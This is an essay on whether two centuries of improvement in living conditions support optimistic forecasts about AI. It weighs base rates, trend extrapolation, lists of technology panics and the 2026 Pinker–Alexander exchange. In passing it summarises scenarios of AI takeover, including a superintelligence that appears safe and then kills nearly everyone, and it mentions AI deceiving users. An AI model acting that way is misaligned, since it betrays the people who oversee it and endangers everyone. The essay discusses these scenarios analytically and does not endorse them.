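# Whether long-run historical improvement supports forecasts about unprecedented technologies

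## The argument from past improvement

The argument from past improvement is that the next disruptive technology will probably turn out well for people because earlier ones mostly did. Living conditions have improved across most of the world for about two centuries, while people lived through one disruptive invention after another. Writers were already making this argument in the 1790s. In 2026, its proponents mostly apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

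The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, an article from July 2026, is a typical example of this argument. It lists nine technologies that alarmed people when they were new: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet together with social media. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would weaken memory. In the 1890s people warned of "bicycle face", a disfigurement that cycling supposedly caused. All nine are now part of ordinary life, and the scares ended "not in ruin but in human flourishing". The article grants that AI could be an exception, but treats the question as a bet and sees little reason to expect one.

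Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Living conditions have improved greatly over the last two centuries, and new technologies did much of the work.
2. Many of those technologies alarmed people at first, and the outcome was nearly always better than they feared.
3. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the respects that decided how they turned out.
4. What happened in most past cases will probably happen in a new case that resembles them.
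5. So AI will probably turn out well.

People who make the argument write mostly about premises 1 and 2, which are historical claims that a reader can check. The argument depends at least as much on premise 3, which often goes unstated. Premise 4 is the assumption behind all learning from experience. Philosophers have long asked what justifies it (the problem of induction), but rejecting it would remove the basis for pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones.

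### Three conclusions in one

The vague phrase "turn out well" can mean that new technologies are beneficial on average, that people will adapt to whatever harm comes, or that no catastrophe will follow. Writers switch between these three claims, often within a paragraph, even though evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

One version of the argument appeals to technology's average benefit. Townhall's *Free AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, as saying that history shows technology "has been a friend of humanity" and that AI will be one too, "if we allow it". To support this claim, someone would have to list technologies, including bad ones, and find a way to weigh the good each did against the harm. Even if the result were very favourable, some people could still have lost out. The Washington Times (2026) makes another version of the argument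 but concedes that progress has always brought disparities in wealth and opportunity.

The claim that people adapt is a claim about those losers. The Emirati newspaper The National rests its case on adaptation, arguing that forecasters underestimate "human adaptability and innovation" more than anything else. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI* describes how the spinning jenny and the mechanical loom put hand workers out of a living but made cloth so cheap that the textile industry ended up employing far more people than before. The industry's growth doesn't show what happened to the displaced workers. They may have found good jobs in the mills, or they may have died poor while other people's children took those jobs. To find out, a historian has to follow the same people, or at least the same towns, from the shock onwards and record how long recovery took and who never recovered.

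The claim that no catastrophe will follow needs evidence about rare events, and averages and recoveries provide little. Townhall raises the possibility that AI could imprison or kill people, reports that specialists think this unlikely but possible, and soon moves on to data centres' water use and electricity prices. People would see a long run of good outcomes if new technologies were safe, but they would probably also see one if each technology carried a small chance of disaster. Near misses would be more informative, as would an account of how a disaster could happen and what would stop it.

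None of the three claims implies the others. A technology can do more good than harm even if the people it ruined never recover, and a society that has recovered from every past shock may still be destroyed by a later one.

### The forecasting terms

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long the draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

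The two-year estimates came from the inside view, which is forecasting from the details of the case itself. Fox's answer came from the outside view, which is forecasting from the record of similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the builder's quotes, and the outside view when they ask what their neighbours ended up paying. The reference class is the set of past cases used for the comparison. For a commuter wondering about tomorrow's train, it might be every weekday this year, or only the snowy ones. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in that set. If the train was late on 30 of the last 100 weekdays, the base rate for lateness is 30 per cent.

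Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the actual eight years a fluke, and says the outside view finds the right ballpark only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Even then, the base rate is just a starting point, which the forecaster adjusts for what is special about the case. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, so their forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate. Most of the disagreement about AI is over which class to choose, since someone who groups it with radio and television starts from a very different base rate than someone who groups it with weapons.

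Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its past direction or rate of change will continue. A parent does this when she expects her child to grow six centimetres next year because the child grew six last year. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of such methods, describes the procedure as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it, and notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve. A straight line and a levelling-off curve can fit the same early points about equally well but later diverge.

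A structural break is a change in underlying causes after which an old trend no longer holds, as when a child stops growing. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, find that a flawed model rarely makes an economic forecast fail by itself, but that breaks do, especially sudden shifts in the average level of the thing forecast. In *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, Hendry gives the example of a moon rocket that a meteor knocks off course. The predicted landing date is badly wrong, even though the physics was correct. A good fit to past data therefore does not protect a forecast from breaks.

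The argument from past improvement uses both methods. Premise 1 extends a trend in living conditions, and premise 2 takes a base rate from a list of inventions. The forecast from the trend can be right when the forecast from the base rate is wrong, because living conditions may keep improving overall through a decade in which one technology does great damage, as long as the others more than make up for it.

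### What it means for the record to support a forecast

Evidence supports a forecast when it raises the probability that the forecast is right, and anyone who claims such support should be able to say roughly how much it does so. The increase depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. In Kahneman's illustration, someone guessing a New York woman's height should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, because tall mothers have such sons more often. Learning that he likes jam should not change the guess, because that is unrelated to her height.

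Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent probability to each of two hypotheses, that nine in ten new technologies do more good than harm and that only half do. The probability that all nine of the Dossier's technologies would do more good than harm is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, under the first hypothesis and 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, under the second. Nine good outcomes are therefore about 200 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the reader should raise its probability from 50 to more than 99 per cent.

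Suppose the same reader thinks it equally likely that each new technology carries a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and that it carries a 1 in 20 chance. The probability of nine technologies without a catastrophe is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, at the lower risk and 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, at the higher. The probability of the lower risk should therefore rise from 50 to about 59 per cent. The nine cases are only weak evidence against a 1 in 20 risk per invention, which would be appalling. They provide no figure for adaptation, because they record what people feared and not how those who lost by each invention fared afterwards.

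Both calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they assume that the nine outcomes were independent, that AI belongs in the same group, and that nobody chose the cases because they turned out well. The Dossier took its nine cases from Techlashed, an online timeline of technology panics built by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. If a writer selects only panics that now look silly, all nine outcomes will be good whether or not technology generally turns out well, so they should not change the reader's probabilities.

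### What makes a technology unprecedented

The standard reply to this argument is that AI is unprecedented, but in a loose sense every earlier technology was too. Writing let people store words outside memory, and the telegraph carried news faster than any rider. The National notes that people have described every technological revolution as unprecedented, and that "in an important sense, each one was". If novelty alone were reason to set the historical record aside, it would also have been reason to do so for these earlier technologies.

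It is more useful to define an unprecedented technology more narrowly, as one that lacks a close past parallel in a respect that affects its consequences. People who call AI unprecedented usually have one of four such respects in mind.

Speed matters because workers need time to adjust. By The National's figures, farming employed close to three-quarters of the American workforce around 1800 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Over two centuries, much of that change could happen as farmers' children took up other work. If it had happened in fifteen years, people would have had to change occupations in mid-career. Scale matters because displaced workers could once move to parts of the economy that a machine had not reached, and a technology that reaches most kinds of work at once leaves fewer places to go. The National grants that AI differs from its predecessors in both speed and scale,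 but still expects adaptation to succeed.

Irreversible harms pose a different problem for the argument from past improvement. People dealt with many of the harms of past inventions by trial and error, which works only if somebody can try again after an error. Once a pathogen has spread, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car.

The remaining feature is the ability to act without a user. A loom does nothing until someone works it, so anything that restrains the weaver also limits what the loom does. Restraining the user has less effect on an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Nuclear weapons can do irreversible harm on an enormous scale, but a person has to launch them.

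All four are objections to premise 3, the claim of resemblance. Anyone who raises one still has to show that past inventions turned out well partly because they lacked the feature in question. One reply is that people have always called new things unprecedented, but this shows only that they use the word too readily, and it could still be true this time.

### Condorcet and Macaulay

The French mathematician Condorcet gave an early and very full version of the argument in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795, the year after his death. The book divides the human past into nine epochs and adds a tenth for the future. In the chapter on the tenth epoch, *Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet notes that natural science rests on the belief that the laws of nature are constant, and asks why the same principle should not hold for the development of human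 faculties. A philosopher may then forecast mankind's future from its history, provided that he claims no more certainty than the number, consistency and accuracy of the observations allow.

The proviso is a good one, but he does not always keep to it. In the introduction he declares that progress may speed up or slow down but can never go backwards, as long as the earth keeps its place in the solar system and no general upheaval deprives humanity of its present faculties and resources. He also considers whether a growing population might outrun its means of subsistence, the objection that Thomas Malthus soon made famous, and judges the danger very remote.

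Thirty-five years later, the English historian Macaulay used the argument against a pessimist in *Southey's Colloquies on Society*, a review published in January 1830. Robert Southey, the Poet Laureate, had written that labourers ate better three hundred years earlier and that the country appeared to be heading for destruction. Macaulay answers that the English were living longer than in any earlier age with reliable records, and that wealth had grown a hundredfold while the population grew tenfold. He then lists the patriots of 1640, Jonathan Swift, the statesmen of 1783 and others who had each announced that the taxes or the national debt of their day would ruin the country. The Dossier's list is a later version of this one. Macaulay asks on what principle people who see "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect nothing but deterioration ahead.

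Macaulay's argument is a strong reply to people who are certain of decline, but it gives weaker support to certainty about improvement, as he seems to have known. He admits that he cannot "absolutely prove" that those who think society has reached a turning point are wrong. He makes an exception for "violent and terrible calamities" like those that brought down the Roman empire. He also attributes England's progress to the prudence and energy of its people, which leaves open what to expect if they lose those qualities.

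### Three positions on the inference

People who disagree about how far the argument reaches mostly hold one of three positions.

- On the default view, past improvement justifies expecting a new technology to be beneficial unless there is strong specific evidence to the contrary.
- On the causes view, past improvement supports a forecast only so far as the causes that produced it will still operate.
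- On the limits view, the record is a poor guide to any technology that differs from earlier ones in the respects that matter.

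## The case that past improvement justifies optimism by default

A long run of improvement could be luck, so people who hold the default view usually also explain why it happened. The economist Julian Simon gave one of the best-known explanations in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), which he wrote to counter the fear, common in the 1970s, that a growing population would soon use up the earth's raw materials.

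### Simon's theory of problem-solving

As a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, look for new deposits and invent substitutes. Most of these attempts fail, but Simon argued that enough succeed that a free society usually ends up better off than if the shortage had never arisen. When wood ran short in England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, people turned to coal, which later powered the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s an American billiards company, worried about the supply of ivory, offered $10,000 for a substitute. The search helped produce celluloid, and many other plastics followed.

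The "ultimate resource" in the title of Julian Simon's book is human ingenuity. A larger population uses more copper, but it also contains more people who might work out how to do without it. Simon backed his theory with a bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the price of metals.

Simon's theory is more useful to a forecaster than the historical record alone because it helps her work out which problems people are likely to solve. A shortage of ivory hurts the people who buy it, and whoever finds a substitute can get rich. There is less incentive to fix a refrigerator that leaks a gas that damages the ozone layer, because the damage doesn't raise anyone's bills. Simon expected rich societies to clean up their pollution too, and many did, though often only after governments passed laws. The process he described also takes time. England needed generations to move from wood to coal, and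 a harm that arrives all at once would not leave time to adapt.

### Pinker and Andreessen

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), much of which charts long-run gains in living conditions. Pinker credits these gains to reason, science and humanism. He denies that progress is a law of nature. In his account, people solve problems, and their solutions create new problems to solve. He expects AI to develop like other technologies, which engineers build in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety.

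Pinker also makes two arguments about AI in the book that don't depend on the historical record. First, he points out that being clever is different from wanting power. Evolution happened to combine the two in humans, but an engineer doesn't need to. Second, he finds the disaster stories incoherent because they require designers brilliant enough to build a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

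Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, goes further in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that human intelligence produced nearly everything people value in modern life, so machines that add to it should produce more. He compares the fear of AI to the moral panics over electric light, cars and radio. He also says that people predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, but that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He doesn't use history to answer the fear that AI will kill everyone. He calls that fear a category error, arguing that a computer program is not alive and has no wants.

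Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, names Simon among its patron saints and declares that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. Andreessen supports this with a list of solved problems, such as darkness, which was solved by electric lighting, but it would also be easy to list unsolved ones. His claim is also too strong to be a default, because no evidence about a particular technology could override it.

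### The versions of 2026

In 2026 writers applied the same reasoning to much more capable systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) accepts that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think. But she calls history "a helpful guide" for times that feel unprecedented, and her full title adds that technology makes lives better, not worse.

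City Journal also cites the 1960s, when factories began to install robots. President Kennedy warned of the "dark menace of industrial dislocation", and a group of academics that included Nobel laureates predicted mass joblessness. Manufacturing employment instead rose by almost 25 per cent over the decade. This is good evidence that eminent people can be wrong about automation, but poor evidence of how robots affect employment, because the first industrial robot was installed only in 1961, at a General Motors plant, and robots were still rare when the decade ended.

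City Journal also expects a gentle transition because firms, regulators and courts will need time to change how they work, even though AI may spread faster than personal computers, which took about 20 years to reach every office desk. This is a claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and readers can check it as AI spreads.

Other writers place the burden of proof on those who warn against a new technology. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson 2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Chilson calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A reader's comment on the newsletter Human Progress bases the burden of proof on history. It argues that every great gain in welfare came from opening doors that earlier generations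 were afraid to open, so the people who want this door shut should have to prove their case. "Every" is an exaggeration, since few people were afraid of sewers or soap.

### A default that evidence can override

The default view is most defensible as a starting point that strong, specific evidence can override. The Dossier and City Journal both allow for this when they grant that AI could be an exception.

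Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of new technologies do more harm than good. Of 1,000 technologies, 50 are then harmful on balance and 950 are beneficial. Suppose also that a worrying test result turns up for 80 per cent of harmful technologies and 8 per cent of beneficial ones. It will turn up for 40 harmful technologies and 76 beneficial ones, so about 34 per cent of the 116 technologies with the result are harmful.

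One strong piece of evidence has raised the estimated risk of net harm from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3. Benefit is still more likely, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for more tests before release. A second result of the same strength, from an independent source, would raise the estimate to 84 per cent.

| Default chance of net harm | After one such result | After two independent results |
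|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

The table shows that Chilson's demand is partly right, because the less likely a harm is to begin with, the more evidence it takes to make it likely. After the same single result, someone who began at 1 per cent can still feel fairly safe, while someone who began at 20 per cent should expect harm. But no single piece of evidence has to be extraordinary, since several ordinary pieces will do if they are independent.

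Someone who is optimistic by default should be able to name a result that would change their mind, because a default that no evidence could change is a fixed conclusion.

### Lists of technology panics

A list of past panics might lower the default chance of harm in this calculation, or it might show that public alarm is poor evidence of harm. The Dossier uses its nine cases to lower the default chance when it calls the historical ledger "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided".

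A collection of false alarms cannot show how common false alarms are. To estimate a base rate, a historian would have to list technologies without regard to how they turned out, then record whether each one alarmed people and whether it did serious harm. The bicycle and everything else on a list of silly panics caused alarm without serious harm, but there are also technologies that fit each of the other three combinations of alarm and harm.

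Machine-rolled cigarettes spread with far too little alarm. American advertisements in the 1940s showed doctors recommending them, and the first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared only in 1950. Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, came onto the market around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Leaded petrol did cause alarm, but not enough. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and New York City banned the fuel. In 1926 a committee reporting to the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a national ban. American drivers kept burning leaded petrol for decades, and the lead harmed children's brains.

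These cases show that some technologies have caused harms that a timeline of panics leaves out. They don't show that most technologies are harmful, since anyone can cherry-pick harmful examples too.

The second use of the list is easier to defend. If people greet nearly every new technology with alarm, then alarm is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose that 80 per cent of beneficial technologies and 90 per cent of harmful ones cause a panic. Learning of a panic should then raise the probability that a technology is harmful from 5 per cent to only about 5.6 per cent. This is a reason to discount alarm itself, but not the particular facts that alarmed people cite. In 1924 an editor could reasonably have ignored a general dislike of motor cars, but the deaths of five refinery workers were a different kind of evidence.

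The same habit of discounting can make people miss a real danger. The British writer Andrew Doyle notes that Guy McPherson, an ecology professor, predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026. Doyle argues that after enough such predictions, people too easily dismiss AI warnings as more doom-mongering, even from someone like Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

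### Warnings that came true

The panic argument also assumes that the old warnings were wrong. *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, argues that many of them came true and that people then stopped minding.

Coffee, a favourite example in arguments about AI, fits this account well. People cite it as a harmless thing that rulers once feared, but rulers mostly feared the coffee house. In December 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because customers used them to spread scandalous reports about his government, and he backed down within weeks. Coffee houses did become places where people organised against their rulers. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. The kings were right about the danger to themselves, but most people today are glad that they lost.

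Several of The Dossier's cases look similar. Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and few people in literate societies know a long epic by heart. People who complained about "Kodak fiends" in the 1880s and 1890s feared that strangers would photograph them without permission, and strangers have done so ever since. The Dossier answers that photography did not end civilization, but these critics had not predicted that it would. It also counts the Reformation among the good results of printing without mentioning the religious wars that followed and killed millions.

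A defender of the default view can accept nearly all of this. Writing may have weakened memory and still done far more good than harm. But the defender has to give up the claim that the people who raised the alarm were bad at predicting. Many of them were right about a loss but overlooked a larger gain, or cared about something their grandchildren did not.

This second possibility makes the verdicts in the ledger less secure. People who grew up with a technology are poor judges of what it displaced because they never experienced it, while those who remember life before the technology may judge more harshly. Two readers who commented on The Dossier's article thought that television, video games and the internet were still ruining families and culture. To score these cases, a historian would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on whether people have got used to it.

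### Pessimism as a bias

Defenders reply that human judgment leans towards pessimism, so forecasters should correct for it. Pinker devotes a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* to this argument. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the availability heuristic. The news constantly reports sudden disasters but rarely a slow decline in child deaths, because the decline doesn't happen on any particular day. Bad events also affect people more strongly than good ones of the same size. Pinker adds that critics tend to seem more serious than people who report good news.

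There is good evidence for these tendencies, and they explain why someone might think the world is getting worse when it is getting better. But research in the same branch of psychology also shows that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, as Kahneman's textbook team was, and a company launching a product is in much the same position. A reader may therefore have reason to give less weight to the predictions of both a frightened newspaper columnist and a confident AI executive, with the size of each adjustment depending on that person's track record.

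A correction for bias also applies only to judgments the bias could have affected. If a laboratory measures how often an AI system deceives its users, the result depends on the method and the sample much more than on the mood of the scientist who ran the test.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and thinks that AI may well kill everyone, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker is the default view's best-known academic defender. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that competitive debates are a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses human bodies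 as raw material.

In the letter, Pinker first objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which summarises a report in The Decoder, he also repeats the argument of his 2018 book that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The site reports that the dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without constraints, and that he wants to meet them with careful engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

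The arguments about intelligence and about the drive to dominate would be just as strong if living conditions had stagnated since 1800. The appeal to safety engineering does depend on past improvement, because the reason to trust engineers with AI is that they made earlier machines safer. It therefore works only if AI companies behave like the engineers in *Enlightenment Now*, who test their products before anyone uses them. According to IT之家, Pinker now concedes that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, and that he underestimated how capable language models would become. The first concession weakens the historical part of his case, because it means AI companies differ from the engineers whose record he relies on.

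Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. In response to the argument about intelligence, he says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point the series will pass human level. His argument needs no deeper theory of intelligence. He supports this common-sense use of the word with a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

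Alexander then says that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019, when GPT-2 was new. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would get past the mistakes of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the dispute, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could do the sum, and City Journal's assurance that AI "can only recount already existing knowledge" may also be proving wrong, since OpenAI claims that one of its unreleased models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

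Macaulay asked why people who had seen nothing but improvement should expect decline. Alexander asks much the same question about AI. His "default hypothesis" is that each generation of models will be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below human level. He too is arguing from past improvement, but in machine capability rather than human welfare. His argument has the usual weakness of trend extrapolation, but it has an advantage over a list of panics because test scores for successive models form a continuous series, so nobody has to choose which cases to include.

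The trend in capability does not settle the rest of Pinker's case. A machine that outperforms people on every test might still have no wish to rule them, and it would take a separate argument to show that it would. Even a very capable system would still need experiments, which could slow it down. But humans need experiments too, so this is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

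On 23 November Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). It opens with the worse of two endings in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligent AI appears safe, and the world gets cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker presents the story as absurd. But if it happened, living conditions would be better than ever just before the end, and a forecaster who relied on them would get no warning.

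Pinker also attacks putting numbers on such outcomes, citing Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter to the two men in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker calling these odds "moods with decimal points". Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban.

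Pinker is right that Alexander's figures are not based on a record of past extinctions. But calling a scenario preposterous also assigns it a very low probability, which needs a reason too. The two positions are far apart. Someone who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new technology will kill everyone and ends at 1 in 5 needs evidence that is about 250 times more likely if the technology will kill everyone than if it won't. A critic can ask Alexander for that evidence, but his defenders can ask why the starting figure should be 1 in 1,000 when it is based on a record of bicycles, radios and other machines that could not have killed everyone.

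## The case that the record supports forecasts only where its causes persist

People who hold the causes view accept that living conditions have improved, but they want to know what caused the improvement before they use it to forecast the effects of AI.

### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the reasoning behind this view in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued against historicism, the belief that history moves by fixed laws towards a definite end. His criticism was aimed mainly at Marxists, but also at people who believe in a general tendency towards "a better and happier state".

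Farnam Street's blog post *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's main example, in which a thread that can carry one pound breaks when someone hangs a two-pound weight on it. Explaining the break takes a law (threads of this kind always break above one pound) and a condition (someone hung two pounds on this one). The law holds whether or not anyone touches the thread, while a trend only describes what happened over one stretch of history, under the conditions of the time. Even when someone has explained a trend, Popper wrote, its persistence "depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions". Marx saw capital accumulating, for instance, but nobody should expect that to continue in a country whose population is falling fast.

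Condorcet inferred continued progress from the constancy of natural laws, which is the mistake Popper describes. A trend can reverse while every law stays the same, just as the same law applies whether a thread holds or snaps.

Popper thought that scientific predictions are normally conditional, of the form "if one thing happens, another will follow." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that human society is none of these.

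This claim is too strict if it means trends are worthless to a forecaster. An actuary can extend the trend in life expectancy by five years without knowing all its causes and will usually be about right, because most conditions change slowly. But she can't foresee a structural break from the trend alone, and a powerful new technology might cause one.

Popper also noticed a problem with the causes view. Every event depends on countless conditions, and historians select a few to call the causes. Someone who tries to predict which few will matter next time will probably choose wrongly. His partial remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear.

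Two causes of past improvement come up often in the debate about AI. New technologies spread slowly enough for people to adjust, and employers kept needing workers, so a good part of the gains reached people as wages. It is easy to imagine either condition failing.

### The forty-year wait for the electric factory

Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving factory machines. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The economic historian Paul David (1990) estimated that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

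When David wrote, economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that about as much time had passed between Edison's first power stations and 1900 as between the first microprocessor and his own paper. If electricity had needed forty years to raise productivity, computers might also need more time.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factories took so long to gain much from electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section of them. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the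 order in which materials passed between them, build lighter single-storey buildings because there were no overhead shafts to support, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

To get those gains, a company usually had to build a new factory, and scrapping one that still worked didn't pay. Electricity from large regional power stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

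Steam had taken even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but according to an article published by the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

Steam and electricity were both general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies used across most of the economy. If such technologies tend to take about half a century to change how people live, Popper would call that a trend, which depends on its conditions. In the factories, those conditions were that electricity was expensive, the old buildings still worked, and using motors well meant redesigning production. An invention that ran on equipment people already owned would avoid some of these delays, though perhaps not the need to redesign production.

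### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is boring or harmless.

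Their argument is that benefits and harms come when people use a technology, which may be long after somebody invents it. They divide the process into invention, innovation (turning a method into products) and diffusion. Diffusion has two parts, because individuals start using a product before organisations rearrange themselves around it. In a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example, a measure and a speed limit for each stage:

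| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
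| Diffusion: adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A better model removes at most the first limit and part of the second. In a follow-up essay from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not predicting that AI will stop improving. They were puzzled when people came round to their view after a disappointing release from OpenAI, because a single model, whether weak or brilliant, is not evidence for or against it.

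Radiology is their favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would obviously read scans better than they did. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that employment and wages in radiology were still rising. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so software that can do each task may still be unable to do the job. He doesn't attribute radiology's growth to any known skill at which radiologists outperform AI. He makes a similar point about AI systems that pass the bar exam, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

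Radiology shows that an expert on a technology can be badly wrong about its effect on a job. But licences, malpractice suits and regulated equipment all slow change in that profession. Freelance translators and illustrators have no such protection, and clients can replace them quickly.

### How fast AI is spreading

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI systems, reports that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. It says the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has also spread faster in the United States than the personal computer did, based on surveys taken at similar points after each technology's mass-market launch.

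*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of students at one elite American college adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It suggests they did so because AI was free and they could use it on devices they already owned. A factory owner in 1900 had neither of these advantages.

AI adoption varies widely around these averages. More than half of working-age adults use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10 per cent in many poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives US adoption rates of 18 per cent in the information sector and 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. These sector figures are far below Anthropic's 40 per cent, so a forecaster has to check who was asked and what they were asked before comparing any two adoption rates.

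Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but most of them may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan accepts that about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but estimates that it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

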